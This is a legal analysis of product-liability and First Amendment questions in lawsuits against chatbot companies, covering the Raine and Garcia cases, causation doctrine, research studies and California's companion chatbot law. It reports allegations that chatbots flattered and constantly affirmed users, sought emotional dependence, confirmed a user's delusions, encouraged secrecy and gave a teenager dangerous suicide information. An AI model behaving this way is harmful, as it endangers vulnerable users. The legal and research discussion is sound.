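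Conway left open whether the output is protected. She declined to decide the question in the company's favor before either side had presented evidence, and she cited a case in which another judge had let claims continue because the law was unsettled and the case was "in its infancy." Character.AI could have raised the defense again later. It read the order the same way, telling Dupré that the court "was not ready to rule" on all its arguments. The case settled in January 2026, before Conway returned to the question. She had refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*), and no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

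Both sides have read too much into the order. Conway did not place AI output "entirely outside the First Amendment," which FIRE, a free speech group, warns against in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). She required only that speech be expressive, although Dupré wrote that it "hinges on intent." Conway agreed with the defendants that Garcia's proposed intent test comes from cases about conduct, such as burning a flag.

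FIRE argues more convincingly that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades, so even a tentative order may influence judges who have nothing else to cite.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia had argued that a chatbot's predictive text is not speech. Her stronger argument was that, even if it were speech, the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful.

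TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported the first in a brief to Conway. It argued that a language model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent, and that the First Amendment should exclude such text just as copyright law does. Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that a company sets some rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own."

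The copyright comparison is weak. Copyright determines who owns a work, while the First Amendment also protects people who want to read it. A newspaper has a right to print facts even though nobody can copyright them. Bergman's description is also awkward for his clients, who allege that companies deliberately gave their chatbots a warm, human manner. If a company did more to shape that manner, it is easier to blame for the result, but it also has a more plausible claim that the manner is its own expression.

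Goldman thinks the question is easy because speech means stringing words together. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that Conway got this wrong. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries about what governments could do if the output had no protection. A state could, for example, order chatbots to recognize only two genders. This risk is a good reason for courts to protect chatbot output from censorship, and they will probably treat most of it as speech. Barrett's example gives little support to the opposite view because her AI tool only removed posts, while a chatbot writes sentences that carry ideas to a reader.

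But speech can still lead to liability. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, points out that the same words can be speech and also incitement, threats or sexual exploitation. The Supreme Court also explained in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) that speech on purely private matters gets less protection than speech on public ones. A chatbot's remarks to one teenager about his family are among the most private kinds of speech.

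### A film, a rock album and a mushroom guide

If a chatbot's output is speech, the companies can cite many past decisions rejecting claims over films, music and books. Two of the most important come from California's appeal courts.

In September 1974, NBC broadcast *Born Innocent*, a drama in which several girls sexually assault another girl in a state-run home. Four days later, minors who had seen the film attacked a nine-year-old girl in a similar way on a San Francisco beach. She sued for negligence and offered to prove that NBC knew of research on children and violence. Her lawyer conceded that the film was not incitement, which is speech intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), Justice Christian held that the First Amendment therefore barred her claim. He feared that networks would otherwise censor themselves, and that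 adults might be able to watch only what was fit for children.

The second case concerned a 19-year-old who died by suicide in 1984 after listening to Osbourne's records for hours. His family alleged that Osbourne had a "special relationship" with troubled young fans and sang to them directly as "you." In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.*, Justice Croskey (1988) upheld the dismissal of their suit before any trial. He wrote that none of the lyrics told anyone to do anything at a particular time, and that no rational person would take a song as a literal command. He also rejected the family's claim under the California law against aiding or encouraging suicide, which some of the families suing OpenAI now cite.

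In the mushroom guide case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) rejected the readers' negligence and warning claims as well as their product liability claim. He held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, and that the publisher could not know what to warn about without checking them.

In the ChatGPT cases, OpenAI has better precedents on this issue than the families do. *Olivia N.* and *McCollum* matter more than Conway's order because both are published California decisions, which Judge Schulman in San Francisco must follow where they apply. Conway's order does not bind him. *Olivia N.* also comes from the appellate district that would hear any appeal from his rulings.

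The families can still argue that a chatbot is different:

- **One reply for one person.** NBC sent the same film to everyone, so protecting the most impressionable child would have changed it for every adult. A chatbot can answer a 13-year-old differently from a 40-year-old, which removes much of Christian's worry, provided the company knows which is which.
- **What the speaker knows.** Osbourne had no idea who was listening. The Raines allege that OpenAI's system tracked their son's decline as it happened.
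- **How people read the words.** Croskey relied on the fact that people understand lyrics as poetry. A private answer to someone who has just described a plan invites a more literal reading. This helps less with Character.AI, which can say that a conversation with a *Game of Thrones* character is fiction.
- **Who wrote them.** Putnam, the publisher in *Winter*, bought finished copies of a book it had neither written nor edited. OpenAI built the system that writes ChatGPT's answers.

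Eugene Volokh gives the best reason not to rely too much on these differences. He notes that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and that only a tiny fraction of any audience acts on such a work. If juries could punish writers for what those few do, authors would have to write for their most fragile readers. But a chatbot company can sometimes tell which user is in danger, which Shakespeare could not do with his readers.

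### What *Moody* adds

*Moody*, the decision that extended First Amendment protection to curating other people's speech, concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behavior, "without any regard to independent content standards."

If that distinction applied to chatbots, a developer that writes detailed rules about its chatbot's values and tone could reasonably claim that the answers express something on its behalf. Chai, which ranked replies by whether users were likely to keep typing, would have a much weaker claim. The First Amendment would offer the least protection to the companies that most clearly trained for engagement, which would help plaintiffs with addictive design claims. But the footnote left the question open, and it concerned feeds of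 other people's posts.

In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a federal court in Illinois rejected, on First Amendment grounds, a claim that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users. According to Goldman, the judge reasoned that calling Roblox "addictive" seemed like another way of saying its interactive features were engaging, and that speech does not lose protection because it is effective. A chatbot company could make the same argument about simulated affection. The decision does not bind judges in California, and Conway did not discuss it.

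### When words lose their protection

Plaintiffs can also argue that even if a chatbot's words are speech, the First Amendment does not protect some of them. Their best California precedent is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city, and broadcast updates on his location. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable, writing that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act."

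That court outranks the ones that decided *Olivia N.* and *McCollum*, but Christian read its decision narrowly. He explained that the station had repeatedly urged listeners to hurry, whereas NBC had not urged anyone to do anything. A chatbot plaintiff who can show repeated urging should therefore quote it as often as possible. K.G.M.'s lawyers instead kept the content of posts out of their case as far as they could.

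Some rulings about individuals go further. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressured her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect her words because they were part of the crime. Minnesota's highest court was more cautious in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a former nurse who posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide because the ban covered too much protected speech, but it upheld the ban on "assisting" suicide, which can include instructing a particular person in how to do it.

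The Minnesota ruling could help either side in the ChatGPT cases. California's law covers anyone who deliberately "aids, advises, or encourages" a suicide, and OpenAI could use the ruling to challenge the words "advises" and "encourages." The Raines could respond that the detailed information ChatGPT gave their son in private was assistance.

The word "deliberately" is a greater obstacle to applying these cases to chatbots. Carter knew what she was telling her boyfriend, but no one alleges that an OpenAI employee wrote the messages Adam Raine received, and the law does not treat a language model as a person with its own intentions. The cases show that a private conversation urging suicide can lose its protection, but they don't show that a company is responsible when its software generates the messages.

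### Sorting the features

To see which parts of a chatbot can be judged as design, ask of each one: would the claim stand whatever the chatbot said?

A claim is about a chatbot's design if the company could have taken the precaution it allegedly failed to take without rewriting any of the chatbot's replies. The test is not whether the chatbot would still have hurt someone if it had recited only mundane information. Judge Kuhl rejected that kind of test for Instagram.

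| Feature | Would the claim stand whatever the chatbot said? | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Yes | Separable |
| Session limits | Yes | Separable |
| Notifications | Yes, if the complaint is about how many there are and when they arrive | Separable |
| Persistent memory | Yes, if the complaint is about what the company stores | Separable |
| Ending a crisis conversation | Yes, because the user's messages are the trigger | Separable |
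| Persona | Partly | Mixed |
| Tone training | Partly | Mixed |
| Endearments | No | Inseparable |
| Agreement with the user | No | Inseparable |

Some of the separable features are easier to defend as design than others. A session limit also restricts how much speech an adult can receive, although courts are more tolerant of restrictions that don't depend on the subject of the speech. Ending a crisis conversation is harder to defend, because the company would have to read what the user wrote and stop the chatbot from talking about one topic. Memory is the least certain of the five. A company can store less without rewriting anything, but the stored details affect the user mainly when the chatbot mentions them.

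Character.AI shows why persona falls between design and speech. According to Garcia's complaint, its characters displayed an ellipsis as if someone were typing. The company could remove that animation without changing the dialogue, but removing the characters' stutters would change what they said.

Tone training is the most important of the mixed features because sycophancy can begin there. A plaintiff could challenge the company's decision to reward replies that users liked, without asking the jury to condemn any particular reply. This challenge would resemble K.G.M.'s attack on autoplay if the reward did not depend on the replies' content, as was the case with Chai. If the company had instead chosen a warm, affectionate style, it could compare itself to a novelist choosing a narrator's voice. Even with a good training claim, the jury would probably have to read the replies, because the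 plaintiff's injury would have come from them.

Goldman objects to Kuhl's line between design and content and rejects any attempt to separate the two, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His argument holds for a chatbot's endearments, but not for a missing age check, which expresses very little. He also wrote that courts could not treat a missing age check as a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online. That is no longer a safe general rule, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on certain sexually explicit websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, though a chatbot that mostly discusses homework would still be a different case.

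### Which claims pass?

Some claims are easy to judge apart from what the chatbot says, such as claims that a company let children use a companion app without checking their ages, sent too many notifications, or never suggested a break. These most closely resemble the claims K.G.M. won on, but they are rarely the most serious allegations in a chatbot suit.

A **failure-to-warn** claim can also be judged apart from the chatbot's speech, since a company can warn users about dependence without changing the chatbot's replies. *Winter* is an obstacle, but Judge Sneed's concern in that case was about making a publisher investigate someone else's book. A company that already tests its own chatbot has less reason to object. It might argue that a court can't force it to speak, but the Supreme Court generally lets governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product.

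The stalking victim in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, a claim that depends mostly on whether the company gave a dangerous person access. The claim would stand even if every answer had been harmless on its own. Vandana Joshi, the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting, makes the same claim. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. That will be easier to argue about the gunman's access to ChatGPT than about the encouragement it allegedly gave him.

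The claims based on California's suicide law fail the test, so plaintiffs need the *Carter* argument for them rather than the K.G.M. one. Claims over bad medical advice also fail. The test can't be applied separately to wrongful death, because that claim depends on whether another claim succeeds.

Deception claims are an exception. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. Her claim depends on what the characters said, but Croskey listed misrepresentation and false advertising among the kinds of speech the First Amendment does not protect. Goldman replies that the characters' statements were part of the game, not marketing. He may be right about an adult who knew the character was invented, but Conway let the claim go ahead because Garcia alleged that her son did not know this.

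The central claims in *Raine* are the hardest to classify as design or speech. The parents say ChatGPT's human-like manner and constant affirmation made their son dependent on it. Those claims have a reasonable chance of succeeding if the evidence is about how OpenAI trained the model, but a much poorer chance if the evidence is mainly ChatGPT's affectionate replies.

### What the K.G.M. appeal could settle

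The court hearing the appeal can't decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, because nobody in K.G.M.'s case complained about words that Meta or YouTube had generated. Its ruling also won't directly address a chatbot's endearments or flattery.

An appellate ruling could settle whether California courts may treat a feature as conduct if it works the same way regardless of content. If the court agrees with Kuhl, chatbot plaintiffs will have good authority for claims about session limits and notifications, and could argue by analogy that training is conduct too. If it decides that arranging a service is itself protected expression, even the claims about session limits and notifications will be at risk.

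The court might also protect some features and not others, deciding, for example, that notifications are conduct but that beauty filters help users express themselves. The jury never said which feature had hurt K.G.M., and in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Supreme Court held that damages may not compensate for the effects of protected activity. The judges might then have to order a new trial, because nobody could tell which features the $6 million award was based on. Chatbot plaintiffs can reduce that risk by requesting a verdict form with a separate question about each feature.

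## How can a plaintiff prove that a chatbot caused harm?

A plaintiff has to prove that the company's fault probably contributed to the injury in more than a trivial way. K.G.M. proved this despite serious troubles at home and at school, so her verdict shows that a jury can blame an app's design for part of a complicated illness. Proof will be harder in most chatbot suits over a death, because the family has to show that the person would probably have lived if the company had been careful. One advantage those families have over K.G.M. is a written record of what the chatbot told the user.

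### The substantial factor test

California judges explain causation to jurors with a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), which sets out the substantial factor test that K.G.M. had to meet. Judges can add, and in some cases must add, that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

Even a very minor contribution satisfies the test if it really did cause harm, but the plaintiff has to show that it more likely than not did. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must rule for the defendant. Lanier's cupcake comparison illustrated only how small a contribution can be. Everyone knows that baking soda makes a cupcake rise, but K.G.M.'s jurors had to decide whether Instagram had affected her at all.

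"Conduct" here means what the company did wrong, not the existence of its product. The Raines therefore have to compare what happened to their son with what would have happened if OpenAI had taken reasonable care, for example by ending conversations about suicide. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed her broken ankles on a defect in her car, and GM offered evidence that the crash would have broken them anyway. The California Supreme Court held that GM was entitled to have the judge explain that theory to the jury. OpenAI will probably want a similar jury instruction about users who were already suicidal.

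An exception applies when two causes operate independently and each would have been enough alone to cause the harm. A California court used it in a 2017 tobacco case. A family could try to rely on it by arguing that the user's illness and the chatbot's encouragement were each sufficient. They would have to prove that the chatbot would have been enough by itself, a much stronger claim than most families make.

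### Years of scrolling and months of conversation

Meta suggested that K.G.M.'s life would have been much the same without Instagram, according to MLex. Its lawyer played jurors a video of her mother screaming at her, Claims Journal reported. A therapist who had treated her for years said she never concluded that either platform had caused K.G.M.'s mental health problems, according to the Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers used the same home life to argue that the companies had preyed on a vulnerable user, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

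California law allowed the jury to agree with her. A defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if a less vulnerable person would have been hurt less, and it is liable for making an existing condition worse. Evidence of earlier trouble can therefore weaken a plaintiff's case on causation but also help her explain why the product affected her so badly. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in the social media litigation are still disputing whether later juries should hear of alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes.

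The rule about existing conditions helps plaintiffs less after a death. A jury can award money for the amount by which a defendant worsened someone's depression, but it can't divide a death that way. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a cancer case that Ayanian cites, a California court held that a doctor's negligence is not a legal cause of death if the patient would probably have died anyway. Suppose an expert thinks a young man would have had a 40% chance of surviving if the chatbot had responded properly. His parents' wrongful death claim would fail. If the chance were 60%, the claim could succeed, and the court would not cut the award by 40% to account for the uncertainty. If the wrongful death claim fails, the parents may still be able to recover through a survival claim for suffering that the chatbot caused before he died.

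When a crisis follows soon after first use, fewer other events could explain it. Adam Raine was asking ChatGPT about geometry in September and died the following April, whereas K.G.M.'s case covered more than a decade of childhood. But compulsive use is harder to prove over a few months, and a user who spent only minutes a day on a chatbot would have the same problem as R.K.C.

| Point to prove | K.G.M. | Suit over a death | Easier for |
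|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Worsened mental health | Death | K.G.M. |
| The user's own account | She testified | Only what the user wrote or told others | K.G.M. |
| Exposure | Usage data, posts and memory | Dated text of each conversation | The family |
| Timing | Many years | Often weeks or months | The family, if the user was well before |
| Last step before the injury | Continued use | The user's own act | K.G.M. |

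Some chatbot plaintiffs are alive and can testify. Paul Hebert sued OpenAI in San Francisco in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm over several months in 2025, according to Tech Observer. He also alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide. A jury could hear him describe his life before and after the alleged harm, as another jury heard K.G.M. He has also founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective and written a book on dependency, so OpenAI's lawyers will probably ask whether he has a personal stake in showing that ChatGPT caused harm.

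### When the last act is the user's own

Courts have often treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. Tyson & Mendes, a law firm that defends companies, expects OpenAI to argue that a chatbot's reply, even if inappropriate, did not cause such a personal and unforeseeable decision.

Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a leading California case, a negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person could still understand and control the act, because the suicide is then an independent cause of the death. The defendant can be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The rule is stricter for a defendant who intended to cause serious distress, who can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

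*Tate* is awkward for some of the families suing OpenAI, because weeks of apparently calm discussion with a chatbot can make a user seem in control of their actions. A psychiatrist might testify that a severely depressed teenager can sound calm and still be unable to stop. A better answer for the families is the general negligence principle that if a precaution is necessary because users may harm themselves, the company can't escape responsibility by calling self-harm unforeseeable.

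The wording of the jury instruction also helps plaintiffs. California's test comes from *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which a 12-year-old boy drowned in a lake and his parents sued. The jury found that the defendants were negligent, but not a "proximate" cause of the death. Chief Justice Lucas and the majority rejected the old instruction, partly because the word "proximate" could lead jurors to look for whatever happened closest to the death. In a suicide case, the closest event would always be the person's own act.

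In suits over violence, the chain of events is longer because the user hurts someone else. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime on an iPhone hit a family's car and killed a young girl. Her parents said Apple should have designed the phone to block the app for drivers. A California appeal court ended the case before trial, holding that Apple owed the family no duty and that its design was too remote from the crash. OpenAI can compare itself to Apple, but the estate of Suzanne Adams can answer that FaceTime did not encourage anyone to drive badly, whereas ChatGPT allegedly confirmed her son's delusions about her.

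### Duties to adults and to minors

A jury can consider whether a company was careless only if the company owed someone a duty of care. In California, everyone must generally take reasonable care not to injure others, but people usually don't have to rescue a stranger from a danger they did not create. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old sued church counselors after his suicide, and the California Supreme Court held that counselors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent it. OpenAI can cite this case because ChatGPT is not a licensed therapist either.

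The Raines can reply that they are accusing OpenAI of making their son's condition worse, not of failing to rescue him. Most of the suits claim both that ChatGPT should have alerted someone and that it encouraged secrecy and validated a plan. A judge could dismiss the first claim because it sounds like a demand for rescue, and allow the second because it sounds like an accusation of creating a danger.

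Reasonable care requires a company to do more for children than for adults, because children are more impulsive and understand risks less well. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the question about danger referred to use "by a minor," so K.G.M.'s win on warnings does little to help an adult plaintiff. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the original ChatGPT cases, and three of the people who died were adults.

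OpenAI can argue that adults are entitled to discuss death, philosophy or despair in private without a company intervening. This is a serious argument, because a rule that made companies interrupt every such conversation would harm many people who only wanted to talk. It is much less persuasive once a particular adult has described a plan. A careful company might then have to do more because it knows about the plan, whatever the person's age.

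### OpenAI's defense in *Raine*

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It relies on four main points, and they do different work in court.

OpenAI first argues that Adam was already at risk, since he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts went back years (Carrier Management, 2025). This supports the argument that he might have died anyway, but it also shows a jury that OpenAI's chatbot had information that he was in danger.

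OpenAI also cites the 100 or more times ChatGPT referred him to help. Tyson & Mendes writes that the chatbot never recommended that he seek help, but the Raines don't go that far. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), they say it sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" while continuing to give him dangerous information. The dispute is therefore about whether a referral could do any good while the same conversation continued. The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, some with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened.

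The third argument is misuse. OpenAI's terms require users to follow policies that forbid using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm," according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI says Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. A jury might accept that this disguise is why the safeguards failed, but the terms are a weak defense. California lets minors cancel most contracts. Misuse also defeats a product claim completely only if it was too extraordinary to foresee, and OpenAI's written ban shows that it foresaw this use.

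Finally, OpenAI claims that the harm came at least partly from Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress," as quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." He also said the company had instructed the model to assume users had good intentions and not to ask them to clarify what they meant.

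Blaming others can save OpenAI money even if it loses. California uses comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose a jury values the loss of Adam's companionship at $10 million and assigns 50% of the fault to OpenAI, 20% to Adam and 30% to other people. OpenAI would owe $5 million, because California makes each defendant pay only its own share of this kind of loss. Jurors would judge Adam against a reasonably careful 16-year-old, not an adult. The K.G.M. jury could assign fault only to the two companies, because its form listed no one else. OpenAI may ask for a form that lists more people, but a lawyer who blames grieving parents risks angering the jury.

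### What a full transcript can prove

Much of K.G.M.'s case depended on memory, and Meta's lawyer repeatedly confronted her with earlier testimony that contradicted it. A chatbot's logs can record the text and time of each message. They can show who first mentioned suicide, how the chatbot answered, whether a referral to a helpline came before or after a harmful reply, and whether the person used the chatbot more as their mood declined.

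Short extracts from chats can mislead jurors in favor of either side. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The company has an interest in calling the extracts selective, but jurors should still see the surrounding messages. Good answers elsewhere in the chats would not excuse one that pushed a boy toward death, but they would affect how jurors judged the company's care, and perhaps which answer they thought he had acted on.

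In the Habib case, the order of the messages matters more than how often particular words appear. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Mathias Habib's father said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. That count suggests a preoccupation, but it doesn't show whether it came from Mathias or the chatbot. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. The logs should show whether it did. Lawyers will have many such logs to review, since the same article reports 33 coordinated suits.

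A transcript doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot's answers. A depressed teenager's diary might also grow darker every month without the diary being the cause. Unlike a diary, ChatGPT answers, but the family still has to prove that its answers changed what happened. An expert could enter the same messages into a more cautious chatbot and show the jury its replies. This would help prove that a safer response was possible, but it would not show whether the user would have called a friend, opened a different app, or died on the same day.

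The plaintiff has to fill that gap with other evidence. A user may have written that a reply changed their mind, or may have done what the chatbot suggested within minutes. Friends may remember that the person stopped confiding in them. To prove failure to warn, the plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Habib's father said that his son "wouldn't have touched it" if he had known of a risk, which resembles the testimony K.G.M.'s mother gave about the phone.

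### What experiments have found

California requires expert testimony when causation is too complicated for common experience, as it probably is when a suicide follows months of conversation with a chatbot. An expert will need to show that chatbots can cause this kind of harm, and then that one did in the plaintiff's case. The research so far is of limited help in showing either.

In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Each group used a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The voices at first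 seemed better than text on both measures, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

In one trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Plaintiffs will want to quote that result, but the researchers did not randomize time spent. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and let people continue if they wished, so people who were already lonely may have chatted longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

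A later experiment is closer to what a plaintiff needs because it varied the disputed feature itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave more than 3,500 people chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. Over four weeks, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking chatbots less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. A month of heavy use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. This is good evidence that a design choice can make people want a chatbot more while they enjoy it less, but it does not show that the design causes depression or suicide, which the researchers could not ethically have set out to test.

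Other studies found no effect, or a benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups' social health did not differ significantly. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of mental illness. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the group that used it, far more than among people on a waiting list. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

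A chatbot company can use the Therabot clinical trial to argue that conversations with chatbots have benefits. But Therabot's developers built it for treatment, and staff watched for dangerous messages. A plaintiff could use the same clinical trial to show what a careful company does.

Tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal messages are better evidence of carelessness than of causation. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbots increasingly serious messages from an imaginary user and reported the results in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, published in Scientific Reports. None of the chatbots met the researchers' full standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 failed even that, often because they did not give a suitable emergency number. Ryan McBain and his coauthors asked three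 chatbots 30 questions about suicide (Fortune, 2025). All three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions, but their answers to slightly less direct questions varied. No suicidal person took part in either test, so neither shows how the answers would have affected one.

Surveys may eventually measure how much chatbots raise a risk, but even a real increase may not be enough to prove one plaintiff's case. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people like the plaintiff would die in a year if the chatbot were carefully designed, and 15 die with the actual design. The design causes five of the 15 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is a third. The statistics alone would not satisfy a court unless that chance passed 50%, which would take more than 20 deaths, over double the original risk. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al.,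 2026), a survey of about 21,000 people, found that daily users of AI had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. That is well short of double, and depression may have led some of them to use AI more. A plaintiff would need evidence from the conversations themselves to raise the chance above 50%.

### Is "AI addiction" a recognized diagnosis?

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists chatbot addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction and lists internet gaming only as a condition that needs more study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognizes both gambling and gaming disorders. K.G.M. won her case against Meta and YouTube even though neither manual lists social media addiction.

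She could do so because the law compensates people for harm whether or not it has a diagnosis. A chatbot plaintiff can claim for depression or anxiety, which are recognized conditions, and describe compulsive use as the way the product caused them. The defense can still challenge the lack of a diagnosis for compulsive use. California judges can exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation, and an expert who says that a user was "addicted" will have to explain how anyone measured it. The "AI-related delusional disorder" in the ChatGPT petition has the same weakness, because delusional disorder is a real diagnosis but the lawyers added "AI-related."

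### A million users a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

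The first figure may only reflect how common suicidal planning is. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had a plan for six weeks of the year, about 0.16% of adults would have one in any given week. A harmless chatbot that people confided in could therefore produce a figure like OpenAI's. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users are worldwide and many people with a plan would never mention it to a chatbot.

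The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, either. If in one week it pushed 2,000 of those 1.2 million people into suicide attempts they would not otherwise have made, and talked 5,000 others out of attempts, there would be 3,000 fewer attempts overall, and OpenAI would still report 1.2 million people. The families of the 2,000 could each be right that ChatGPT caused the attempt, even though the overall benefit would matter when a jury weighed the design's risks against its advantages.

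The count is much better evidence of foreseeability. A company that knows it has a million such users each week can't say they were unexpected, and at that scale even a rare kind of bad reply will reach many people in danger. OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam Raine died, so his parents need records of what it had measured by then. The messages it allegedly flagged are a start. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, six months after publication, so his family can cite the estimate itself.

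## What do new statutes and state lawsuits change?

New statutes impose on chatbot companies a duty of care to some users that doesn't depend on the K.G.M. verdict, and states can sue these companies without proving an injury to any particular person. Neither change is much help to the families who have already sued. California's companion chatbot law took effect on January 1, 2026, after the injuries in most of their suits, and if a state wins its own suit, the money goes to the state. The California law also doesn't forbid addictive design, so a user who blames a chatbot's flattery or simulated affection still needs an argument like K.G.M.'s.

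### When a statute sets the standard of care

The jurors in K.G.M.'s case had to decide for themselves what a reasonably careful platform would have done. A plaintiff who claims negligence per se, as some of the ChatGPT plaintiffs already do, can instead show that the defendant violated a safety statute, just as someone hit by a driver who ran a red light doesn't have to prove that a careful driver would have stopped.

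California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

1. The defendant broke a law.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The law aims to prevent that kind of injury.
4. The law aims to protect people like the victim.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

Under negligence per se, a plaintiff can prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a statute, but must still prove causation. The doctrine varies by state. In Washington, breaking a statute usually counts only as evidence of negligence.

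A violation of California's companion chatbot law would be easier to prove than a violation of the ban on aiding suicide that the ChatGPT plaintiffs cite, because most of the chatbot law's duties don't depend on what the company intended.

### What California's law requires

The law, Senate Bill 243, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like" responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, some video game characters, and simple voice assistants.

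A company that offers a companion chatbot in California must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors; and
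- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

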